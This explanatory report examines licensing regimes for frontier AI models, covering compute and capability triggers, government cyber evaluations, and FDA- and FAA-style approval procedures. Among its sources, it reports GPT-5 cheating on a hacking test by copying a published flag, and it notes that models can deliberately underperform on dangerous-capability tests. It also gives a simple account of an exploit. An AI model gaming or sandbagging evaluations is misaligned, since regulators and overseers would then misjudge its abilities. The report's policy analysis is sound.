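# Licensing access to highly capable AI models: how it works and what it costs

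## What it means to license an AI model, and why it is proposed

A licensing regime for artificial intelligence (AI) requires a government body's permission before anyone may do certain things with a highly capable AI model, which can include training, releasing or using it. Proposals for licensing concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable of their time. Supporters worry that such a model could help someone do large-scale harm, for instance by breaking into the computers of a hospital or a power company. Governments already license aircraft, medicines, nuclear reactors and banks in a similar way. As of December 2026, the United States has no law requiring licenses for frontier models.

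### A ban with exceptions

A licence is a kind of permit, which *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) defines as an agency's permission to do something that a statute would otherwise forbid. The agency has discretion over whether to grant it, and a court can review the decision. A general permit authorises a whole category of activity in advance, and anyone in that category may go ahead unless the agency withdraws its approval. A specific permit is harder to get, because the agency must first examine the applicant's plans. Most AI proposals would require a specific permit, or licence, before anyone deploys a model above some level of risk, as Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) report in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*.

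According to Scott's *Licensing as a Tool of Regulation and Governance*, a typical licensing regime has four parts: an application process, a licence with terms and conditions, powers to monitor the holder, and sanctions. Scott ranks revocation as the heaviest sanction, above criminal prosecution, because a convicted firm can usually go on trading, while a firm that loses a mandatory licence has to leave the market.

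This gives an agency a great deal of power. The legal scholar Richard Epstein condemned permitting in practice as a "racket" for administrative abuse. The original 2014 version of *The Permit Power Revisited* accepts that the power is vast and open to abuse, but calls most of the critique an incomplete caricature of how permitting works.

### What licensing is often confused with

Suppose a developer has finished a model that can break into computer networks and plans to publish it next week. Licensing differs from its alternatives in who could stop the release and when.

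Under a registration scheme, a developer must tell the government about a model but may then go ahead. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes a registry to which developers would report a model's size, training data, test results and known risks, without having to meet any standard or pass any test. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, expressly rule out licensing requirements. But in Hadfield's design, commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so the government could halt a dangerous model by suspending its registration. This comes close to a general permit, under which release is allowed until the government objects. Scott warns that conditions attached to a register can turn it into a licensing regime in practice, perhaps without the procedural protections that licence applicants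 normally have.

Disclosure duties leave the release decision with the developer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points to periodic reports under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The RAISE Act also prohibits deployments that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But as *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits* points out, neither state law lets anyone block a release, because the developer writes its own safety protocol and enforcement comes afterwards.

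Liability applies later still, once someone has suffered harm. A court can then make the developer pay, and the prospect of paying may make the developer more careful beforehand. That prospect is a weaker deterrent if the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

The developer may also choose to withhold the model even though no law requires it to. It can lift the restriction whenever it wants, and a competitor with an equally capable model need not restrict its own.

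De facto licensing is government control over release or access that works like a licence although no law requires one. It falls between a company's free choice and a statutory licence. It is not a permit under Biber and Ruhl's definition, because it has no basis in statute, and a developer who objects may have no formal decision to challenge in court.

### One model, three licences

A licence can attach at three points in a model's life. Imagine a company that plans to build a model called Heron.

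**Training.** Before the company starts training, it applies for a development licence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how this requirement could develop from lighter ones. Companies would first notify the government of a planned run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for approval, as operators do for rocket launches. Heron's application would describe the capabilities the company expects, its protection against theft and its plans for testing. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) would have developers make a safety case, a structured argument that the model is acceptably safe, before development begins. The data centre might need a licence too. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, gives the example of Microsoft obtaining approval for its data centres and OpenAI then applying to train a model in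 one of them.

Licensing would start this early because a model can matter before its release. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue in *Frontier AI Regulation* that thieves may steal it, or the company may use it internally and never publish it. Charnock and colleagues observe that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate their own AI research, with little outside oversight. A licence required only for release would not cover Heron if the company never released it.

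**Release.** Heron is now trained, and tests show that it writes good software and is unusually good at finding security flaws in other people's. The company applies for a release licence, which is government permission to make the model available. Anderljung and colleagues compare this stage to the approval of medicines, which a manufacturer may sell only after proper testing. The regulator could refuse, or it could grant the licence on condition that the company verifies its customers' identities and watches for misuse. Smith notes that a release licence might also depend on how safely the developer trained the model, which would let a single licence cover both training and release.

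**Use.** The regulator lets everyone use Heron's ordinary functions but reserves the flaw-finding for approved users, meaning people or organisations that have passed vetting. A hospital's security team gets access by applying and showing who it is and which systems it wants to test, while an anonymous account is refused. The US Federal Select Agent Program is a precedent. It requires most people who possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins to register, undergo security assessments and submit to inspections. Anderljung and colleagues cite it instead as an example of approval during development.

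Controlling who uses Heron requires running it on computers that the company controls. If the company released Heron as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, nobody could check the hospital or turn the anonymous account away.

### Why the same skill serves attack and defence

Heron's ability to find flaws is dual-use, meaning it has both harmful and beneficial applications. Software security illustrates the difficulty this creates well.

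A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider make it do something its owner did not intend. Suppose each message sent to a hospital's booking system starts with a number giving the message's length, and the system does not check this number. An outsider sends ten characters, labels them as ten thousand, and asks the system to repeat the message. The system returns the ten characters followed by whatever lay next to them in memory, which might include passwords. The missing check is the vulnerability, and the mislabelled message is an exploit, which is an input or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A patch is the vendor's correction, here a check that the stated length is true, and it protects only the hospitals that install it. A zero-day vulnerability is one that attackers can use before the vendor knows of it or has fixed it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial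 Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) explains that the name refers to the zero days defenders have had to prepare.

To find this flaw, a model has to read the code, notice the missing check and construct a message that demonstrates the flaw. This helps an attacker, but it also helps a defender, who needs to know whether the flaw is real and whether the patch closes it. The defender then reports the flaw to the vendor, while the attacker sends the message to the hospital's server. Anderljung and colleagues argue more generally that the harmfulness of a model's action may depend almost entirely on context that nobody can see while developing the model. They add that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses also hinders good ones. This is a large part of the argument for licensing users as well as models, since vetting the user can supply some of the missing context.

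It is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more from such a capability. Anderljung and colleagues thought that automated discovery could ultimately favour defence, provided that defenders find and patch flaws more effectively than attackers find and exploit them. Restricting access is an attempt to give defenders that advantage. Security researchers commonly report a flaw to the vendor first and publish it only after the vendor has had time to produce a patch. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that AI developers similarly refrain from openly releasing potentially dangerous models until they can do so safely. The corresponding access policy, called differential access, gives defenders more of a capability or gives it to them earlier.

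### From terms of service to a government agency

Brundage and colleagues used the phrase "central access licensing" in a report that grew out of a 2017 workshop at Oxford. They meant a private licence, like the kind a copyright owner grants. A provider would keep the model in its own data centres, and customers would use it remotely under terms that forbade malicious use. Limits on speed would make some large-scale attacks harder. The report also warned that attackers might reconstruct a model from its answers, and that concentrating AI services in a few organisations could itself lead to abuse.

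Another proposal in the same report is closer to today's practice of giving access to approved users. Developers would share especially hazardous capabilities, such as automated hacking, only with organisations that met security criteria or agreed to inspections. Other members of the group or a third party could carry out the inspections, so the arrangement would not need a government.

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called for a licensing agency in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley then proposed an independent body to license companies that deploy sophisticated general-purpose models. According to Guha and colleagues, the proposal would have required licence holders to test models before deployment, report incidents and submit to audits.

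The fullest argument from that year is the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, whose 24 authors included academics, policy researchers and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The argument rests on three difficulties. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, during training or after release. Safeguards on a released model can fail against determined users. Capabilities also spread. For example, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Penalties imposed afterwards cannot recall such a model, so the paper considers requiring permission beforehand.

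Some of the companies that would hold licences helped to argue for them. Their interest is a reason to examine the design of a licensing scheme closely, but it does not refute the argument. Biber and Ruhl observe that the fixed costs of permits burden small firms most and give incumbents an advantage, and Anderljung and colleagues themselves urge regulators to counteract this.

Guha and colleagues questioned whether language models were the right thing to control. They noted that synthetic biology and home-made pathogens had caused alarm in 2010, but the predicted disasters did not happen. They also showed that Wikipedia provides pointers much like those in a widely reported 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which students asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic. They suggested that laboratories and suppliers of raw materials might be better points of control.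 This objection is stronger for biology than for software. Someone still has to grow a pathogen in a laboratory, whereas an exploit is code, so a model that can write a working one has done much of the attacker's job.

### When licensing would be justified

Anderljung and colleagues reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, and only where evidence suggests a potential for large-scale harm and other regulatory approaches appear inadequate. They did not recommend it for the models of 2023, which they thought might not pose risks severe enough to justify the burden. They count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk of harm compared with what people could do without it, and better defences elsewhere can lower a model's risk over time.

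Even if those conditions were met, a government would need more before it could issue licences. The paper also calls for standards and tests that specify what a licence requires, and for a technically informed process to keep them current. Regulators need enough expertise of their own to avoid depending on the companies they supervise. Burdens on research and smaller developers should be as low as the purpose of licensing allows.

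The evidence condition is in tension with the reasons for licensing. If dangerous capabilities emerge without warning, proof of large-scale harm may arrive after release, when a licence is least useful. Anderljung and colleagues respond by defining frontier models as those that *could* be dangerous, so that precautions apply before anyone has demonstrated the danger. This also places a burden on some harmless models. The size of that burden depends on how well tests can distinguish harmless models from dangerous ones, and in early 2024 Smith described the science of AI evaluation as very much in its infancy.

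### The events of 2026

According to the Hoover Institution, the Trump administration published a legislative framework in March 2026 that urged Congress to set a uniform national standard for AI. In April Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public and offered it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. President Trump postponed signing an executive order on frontier models in May, then signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order keeps early government access voluntary and is not to be read as a licensing requirement, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. The government also turned to export controls in June. By early December Congress had several bills before it that would let the government block a dangerous model, but none had become law.

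## How a model is classified as high-risk

A licensing law must include a rule, called a trigger, that specifies which models need a licence, because no regulator could examine every model. The trigger can depend on the amount of computing used in training, the results of capability tests, what people use the model for, or the size of the company that built it. Any trigger will sometimes exempt a dangerous model and sometimes require a licence for a harmless one. The four triggers differ in which error is more common and in who can notice it.

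### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For the main phase of training, engineers commonly estimate it as six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Suppose Heron, the imaginary model that is good at finding software flaws, has 200 billion parameters and is trained on 7.5 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute for that phase is 6 × 200 billion × 7.5 trillion = 9 × 10^24 operations.

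The developer calculates the training compute itself, and a regulator can roughly check the figure against the number of chips in the data centre and how long they ran. The developer also knows the figure before training begins, when there is no model to test, which makes compute an obvious trigger for a development licence.

The European Union's AI Act uses compute in this way, though for a different purpose. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning risk large enough to affect the EU market or society as a whole, if training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, and it may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below this threshold. The developer of a model classified as posing systemic risk must test it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents, but doesn't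 need permission to release it. The Commission's powers apply after release, and since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model and if necessary restrict its availability, as Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that no research shows that models above that figure in particular are likely to cause a catastrophe. Most supporters of the bill defended the number as a rough proxy for the generation of models after GPT-4.

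Counting the operations is also difficult. Heron's 9 × 10^24 operations are below the EU threshold, but they cover only the main phase of training. Ball and Ramakrishnan report industry estimates that later phases take 10 to 20 percent of the total. At 15 percent, Heron's total is about 1.06 × 10^25, above the threshold. The AI Act counts those phases, along with the computation used to generate artificial training data, but another legislature could decide differently. It would also have to decide whether to count failed runs that the developer restarts, and how to treat a small model whose design was discovered by a larger, covered model. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect US states to answer such questions differently, so a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another. They also expect some developers to arrange their training to stay just under the threshold.

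A more serious problem is that training compute has become a poor guide to ability. In the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. It does better on many tasks when given more time to reason, but this happens after training, so a threshold based on training compute does not measure it. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

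Better training methods steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that the compute required falls to about a sixth of its previous level each year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 after about 15 months, and a law with a threshold of 10^26 would by then exempt new models that have it. To keep covering them, the regulator would have to lower the threshold by five-sixths every year. The paper's figure is a general estimate, and the compute needed for a particular skill, such as finding software flaws, may fall faster or more slowly.

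The threshold of 10^26 operations already looks too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high, so a regulator could not have relied on them.

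A lower threshold would cover such models, but it would also cover a growing number of ordinary ones as computing gets cheaper. SB 1047's sponsors responded to this objection by amending the bill to cover only models that also cost at least $100 million to train, which would have exempted cheap models even if they were dangerous. Compute can help a regulator choose which models to test, but it is weak evidence that a particular model is dangerous.

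### What capability tests measure

The alternative is to test what a model can do. Governments, developers, universities and private firms all run such tests, and tests for hacking are among the most developed. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, has tested AI cyber capabilities since 2023. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test the institute gave to that model, which Anthropic withheld in April 2026.

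In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, as proof. The institute sorts these tasks by difficulty. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of its attempts at that level.

Such tasks test separate skills, whereas a real attack requires dozens of steps across several machines. The institute therefore built "The Last Ones", a cyber range, or simulated network for practising attacks. It has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking full control of it, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

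The simulated company had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that real networks often have. The test did not penalize Mythos Preview for actions that would have set off security alerts. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

In December the AI Security Institute published results from a harder range, Zero Energy. According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders planted no route for an attacker to find. The institute spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs.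 Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

This partly addresses the doubt about Mythos Preview's result, because Zero Energy follows many of the practices that security experts recommend. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model a head start and that there was still no security team watching. An alert team might have stopped some of the runs.

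The AI Security Institute had also disabled the model's cyber safeguards for the tests in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with it. A licensing authority would have to decide whether to classify the model with or without its safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in the company's own tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the developer keeps the model on its own computers, most users meet the version with safeguards. For an open-weight model, or one that might be stolen, the version without safeguards is the safer basis for classification, since anyone who has the weights can try to remove the safeguards.

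### How test results mislead

A licensing rule turns a test score into a yes-or-no decision, so it matters how much the score depends on the test's set-up. One example is ExploitBench, which CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has used to compare models. The security researcher Seunghyun Lee and a colleague built it because they wanted data. Press accounts of Mythos Preview had ranged from the end of human security work to pure hype, the colleague explained on the website of the security company Bugcrowd. The test uses 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. According to The Decoder, it has a 16-point scale with five tiers, from triggering a flaw to executing any command on the target system.

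Mosk (2026) gives a second set of scores in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* and attributes them to CAISI and OpenAI. The percentages in the first two rows below are shares of the 16 points.

| Set-up | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| With occasional human hints (The Decoder) | 9.90 points (62%) | 5.51 points (34%) |
| Without hints (The Decoder) | 9.55 points (60%) | 4.30 points (27%) |
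| CAISI and OpenAI figures (Mosk) | 57.2 | 40.7 |

Mythos Preview leads in every row, so the ranking is solid, but GPT-5.5's score ranges from 27 to about 41. If the scales are comparable, a threshold of 35 percent would have covered GPT-5.5 on one set of figures and exempted it on the other two. The British results show the same problem on a smaller scale. Riegler and colleagues cite a later AI Security Institute figure of 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks, so a threshold of 70 percent would have covered the model under the first published figure but not under the later one.

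Scores also rise when a model can use more tokens. The AI Security Institute capped each attempt on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the cap. An attacker with more money could go beyond that limit. Riegler and colleagues conclude more generally that a developer's test gives a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone else may have better tools, more computing power or better prompts. They add that models can deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities.

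Other faults make a model look more capable than it is. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman on CAISI's research blog, discusses models that pass a test without showing the skill it is meant to measure. In one case, GPT-5 searched the internet for a published solution to a hacking task and submitted the flag it found there. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, identified three such cases for GPT-5 and one for OpenAI's o3 on a set of 40 tasks. Researchers found these few cases only by reading the transcripts.

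Tests also become too easy as models improve. When Anthropic released its results for Mythos Preview, it found no public exploit benchmark that was hard enough for the model. Epoch AI, a research group, observes that scores were close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, which made it hard to see that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. ExploitBench showed the difference, but GPT-6 Astra then achieved a perfect score on it, as Gooding reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

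OpenAI also ran a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, on which the same model scored 39.0 percent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. One possible reason for the gap is that older flaws are better documented, so some may have been in the model's training data. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on the company's own tests, which use real software and hardware, the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 39 percent of the hard ones and none in the top "elite" class. A statute that named one public benchmark and one pass mark would soon be out of date.

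Even a good test classifies only the version tested. In May the AI Security Institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview with the same name. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version, and completed a second range that the earlier version could not, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. A regulator therefore needs a rule for when an updated model counts as a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that anyone can write a good one, because a strict rule would require a new filing after every minor adjustment and a loose one would miss important changes.

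They also object to the incentives. If discovering a dangerous ability triggers regulation, developers have a reason not to look for one, and for now the public depends on them to look. Compulsory testing by an outside body would weaken this objection, though the developer would still know best where to search.

### The classified threshold in Executive Order 14409

The United States already has a process for setting a capability threshold. Section 3(a) of Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for the cyber capabilities of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model should count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, makes the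 decision but must consult the National Cyber Director and other officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define the term and that the benchmark was due by 1 August. Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that could help somebody make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

The government has reasonable grounds for keeping such a test secret. If the tasks are public, models can look up the answers online and developers can train for them. A developer that knew the pass mark would also know exactly how far to hold down its model's score to avoid designation. Publishing the tasks might also reveal which attacks the government considers most serious, or flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

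The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model will meet the threshold, and that the criteria will not go through the public comment process usual for federal standards. A developer can reduce the uncertainty by asking the government for a determination while the model is still under development. But a foreign developer would have to give the model to an American intelligence agency to do this, which Ropes & Gray expects to raise security concerns in the developer's home country.

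Contesting a classification is even harder. The order creates no right that developers can enforce in court, and it allows the agencies to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". In the EU, by contrast, a developer can use a published threshold to determine whether its model is covered, and then argue for an exception.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In an early version of Riegler and colleagues' experiment, a program appeared to identify every flaw in a test application. They then discovered that their scoring code was reading the answers from comments in the source code. They found the error because they could inspect the code, which a developer facing a classified benchmark cannot do.

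The NSA has a stronger case for keeping its test tasks secret than for keeping the standard secret. An examination board keeps its questions secret but publishes the syllabus and the pass mark. The NSA could likewise describe the level of ability that leads to designation, such as taking over a hardened company network without human help, and let outside experts with security clearance check the scoring. This would reveal a little about the threshold. While the framework remains voluntary, a wrong designation does limited damage because a developer can decline to take part. If Congress required a licence based on the same test, a company could lose the right to sell its product because of evidence it had never seen.

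### Is the model the right thing to test?

All these tests score a model, but a model always runs as part of a larger system. In a hacking test, it runs inside a harness, which is software that gives it tools, stores its notes and controls what it does next. Riegler and colleagues argue that offensive capability is a property of the model, harness and test procedure combined. On this view, the operator also matters, because someone has to build the harness and choose the task.

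In a small experiment, the researchers planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines and tested a model far below the frontier, one that runs on a consumer laptop. Combined with a full set of conventional security tools, the model found all nine. Without the hand-built tools, it could not demonstrate any of the flaws, although it pointed to two of the right lines. Crediting the nine discoveries to the model alone would therefore have greatly overstated its ability.

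The experiment is too narrow to support much by itself. The researchers had refined their tools against the same nine flaws and did not try a larger model, so they do not claim that harnesses matter more than models. They cite stronger evidence from another group, which tested the same model in different harnesses and found that its success rate on 89 tasks ranged from 20 to 80 percent. A model could therefore fall below a licensing threshold in the regulator's harness and exceed it in a customer's.

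The law is hard to apply to whoever builds the harness. Under the European Commission's guidance, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the original training compute, and building a harness takes none. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, even though compute thresholds would exempt each of them.

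Licensing models may still be worthwhile. Riegler and colleagues call restrictions on models necessary but not sufficient, and concede that the argument partly supports restriction. If a developer cannot tell what others will get its model to do, withholding it is a sensible precaution. A regulator also has few alternatives to restricting models, since anyone with the expertise can write and share a harness. It can, however, require better measurements. Riegler and colleagues want developers to publish their results as lower bounds and state the test conditions, and they want independent testers to have the resources to try what the developer did not. They also want evaluators to report the model's contribution separately from that of the tools.

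### Intended use

A use-based trigger depends on what people do with a model rather than what the model can do. The organisation that deploys the AI usually has to classify its own use. The EU's separate category of high-risk AI systems works largely this way and covers uses such as hiring. Riegler and colleagues report that the EU has postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

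Texas considered a broad version, HB 1709, until March 2025. The bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to jobs or to services such as banking and health care. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of an employer who advertises a job on social media. An algorithm decides who sees the advertisement, so the employer might have had to write an impact assessment. Asking a chatbot to help draft the job description might also have required one.

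A use-based trigger tends to err in the other direction, by missing models that pose the dangers that motivate licensing. Heron's stated purpose would be to help programmers, which is accurate but doesn't indicate its ability to find flaws. A criminal who used that ability would not file an assessment. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some risks arise before anyone uses the model. If training has made a model prone to deceiving people, its users may be unable to detect this and may be among the victims. Use is a better basis for deciding who may have a restricted capability than for deciding which models are dangerous.

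### The size of the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies rather than models or uses. Their sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. A regulator can check this figure in the company's accounts without much technical expertise. They estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers.

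Supporters of entity-based regulation, which applies to the company rather than to each model, compare AI companies with banks. Regulators can sensibly approve medicines one at a time because a medicine does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They supervise a bank as a whole because its failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight. AI developers change their models constantly, and some of the risks they create, such as sabotage by an employee or the theft of a valuable training method, are not properties of any model. An entity-based law could cover these risks, as well as models that a company uses internally and never releases, and it would not need to define what counts as a new model.

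A company might try to avoid the trigger by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. They give more weight to the objection that the trigger covers too little. If Heron's developer spends $400 million a year, Heron is exempt no matter how well it finds flaws. A small group that adapts a powerful open-weight model would also be exempt. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier, and they suspect that strict controls on possessing such models would threaten personal liberty without working well.

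The trigger identifies only which companies to supervise. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately take no position on whether that supervision should mean disclosure rules or something closer to the regime for nuclear power plants. A regulator that wanted to license releases would still need capability tests to decide which of a covered company's models were dangerous enough to hold back. Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss a mixed design, in which training a single model with more than 10^26 operations would bring the whole company under the law. That would cover a smaller developer with one very large model, but on Kaplan's figures it could miss a company that reached the frontier with less compute.

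## How a release licence would be granted, refused and withdrawn

Once a trigger covers a model, someone has to decide whether the developer may release it. Tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, so the evidence will often be inconclusive and the decision will depend heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Without a licensing law, a developer may release a model unless the government has legal grounds to stop it. Under licensing, or what Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) calls approval regulation, the developer must first use experiments to satisfy a regulator that the model is safe.

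Salvador recounts the disaster that moved American drug law from the first system to the second. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested whether the liquid was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical used as antifreeze. More than 100 people had died by the time the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recovered the last 234 gallons. A 1938 law then required manufacturers to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it.

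### From application to decision

Salvador's procedure for AI follows the one that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to certify types of aircraft. If it applied to Heron, the company would apply for a training authorisation before training, which resembles the development licence described earlier. The application would include a timetable, and the regulator would verify the agreed safety and security measures. The company bears the burden of proof, but because there is no model to test yet, it mainly has to show that it has a credible plan and can protect the model from theft.

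While Heron is in training, the company and the regulator draw up a "certification basis". The regulator lists the requirements for legal release, and the company plans experiments to show that Heron meets each one. For example, the regulator might require that the public version not write working exploits for unpatched software. To test this, the company might give professional hackers a month to make it write one. The company does not have to disprove a danger that is missing from the list, so the regulator has to identify the dangers in advance. Salvador considers writing a specific, complete and testable list one of the main unsolved problems.

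After training, the company has to pass every test, and proposals disagree about who should check the results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories to examine, a government tester could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. It also warns that a release requirement is effective only to the extent that CAISI, the government's testing centre, has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* prefers private verifiers because "the tests don't exist yet". That claim is too strong for hacking, since Britain's AI Security Institute has built tests that clearly separate one generation of models from the next, but it is more plausible for dangers that testers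 have studied less.

If Heron meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card that sets the conditions of release, along with instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards. If the evidence on any requirement is in doubt, the regulator refuses the licence because the company has not met its burden of proof.

A deadline can allow a release that the regulator never approved. Under the 1938 drug law, manufacturers could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Amendments in 1962 extended the period to 180 days and required the FDA to approve a drug before it could be sold. A 180-day period would be very long for AI, since a model such as Claude Mythos Preview can improve markedly within about a month.

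### Where aircraft, drugs and reactors are poor guides

Salvador cites aviation's safety record as a reason to copy the FAA. As of 2024, American commercial aviation had had only two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That figure excludes accidents abroad in FAA-certified aircraft, such as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Aircraft certification also builds on a century of accident investigations, and engineers know what load a wing must bear and how to test it. Salvador lists both the requirements and reliable experiments as open problems for AI, so an AI regulator would copy the FAA's procedure without most of the knowledge it is based on.

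*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that the FAA approves an aircraft design and then separately approves the manufacture of duplicates. The second approval would add little for AI, because a developer can copy a model perfectly at almost no cost. The first is harder to apply to AI, because a model's design keeps changing, whereas aircraft change slowly.

Mark and Scher like the FDA's process because the regulator is involved at every stage, which should reduce surprises after approval. But a drug trial tests a stated dose for a stated disease, and the patient who takes the risk also hopes to benefit. Heron would benefit programmers but might harm a hospital that had never used it. Some of Heron's users would also spend weeks looking for a way round its safeguards, whereas patients in a trial don't try to make the drug dangerous.

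Mark and Scher take the idea of building in protection against accidents from nuclear regulation. A reactor's operator needs one permit to build it and another to run it, and the finished reactor must have features that prevent accidents. For AI, they suggest disconnecting the computers that hold a model from outside networks and preventing anyone from copying the model out. The comparison works reasonably well while the model stays in the developer's data centre, but revoking the developer's licence would not stop a thief from using a stolen copy.

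AI also differs from all of these industries in how useful an unapproved product can be inside the company. A drug company gains nothing by giving its staff an unapproved medicine, but an AI company can use an unlicensed model for its own research as soon as training ends. Salvador ranks such unsanctioned deployment among the main challenges, and recommends regulating from early development onwards and doing more research on how to track and detect large uses of computing power.

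### Renewal, suspension and appeal

Drug and aircraft approvals generally last until the regulator finds a reason to withdraw them. If a licence expires, the holder must show again that it qualifies. An American reactor's first operating licence lasts up to 40 years, but a licence for an AI model would need a much shorter term, or a new review after each important update.

The US Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, favours existing licence holders. If a holder applies on time to renew a licence for a continuing activity, the licence does not expire before the agency decides on the application. If the regulator fell behind, models already licensed would therefore stay on the market while new ones waited. The act also normally requires an agency to give a holder written notice and a chance to comply before withdrawing a licence, although the agency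 can act faster when public safety requires it.

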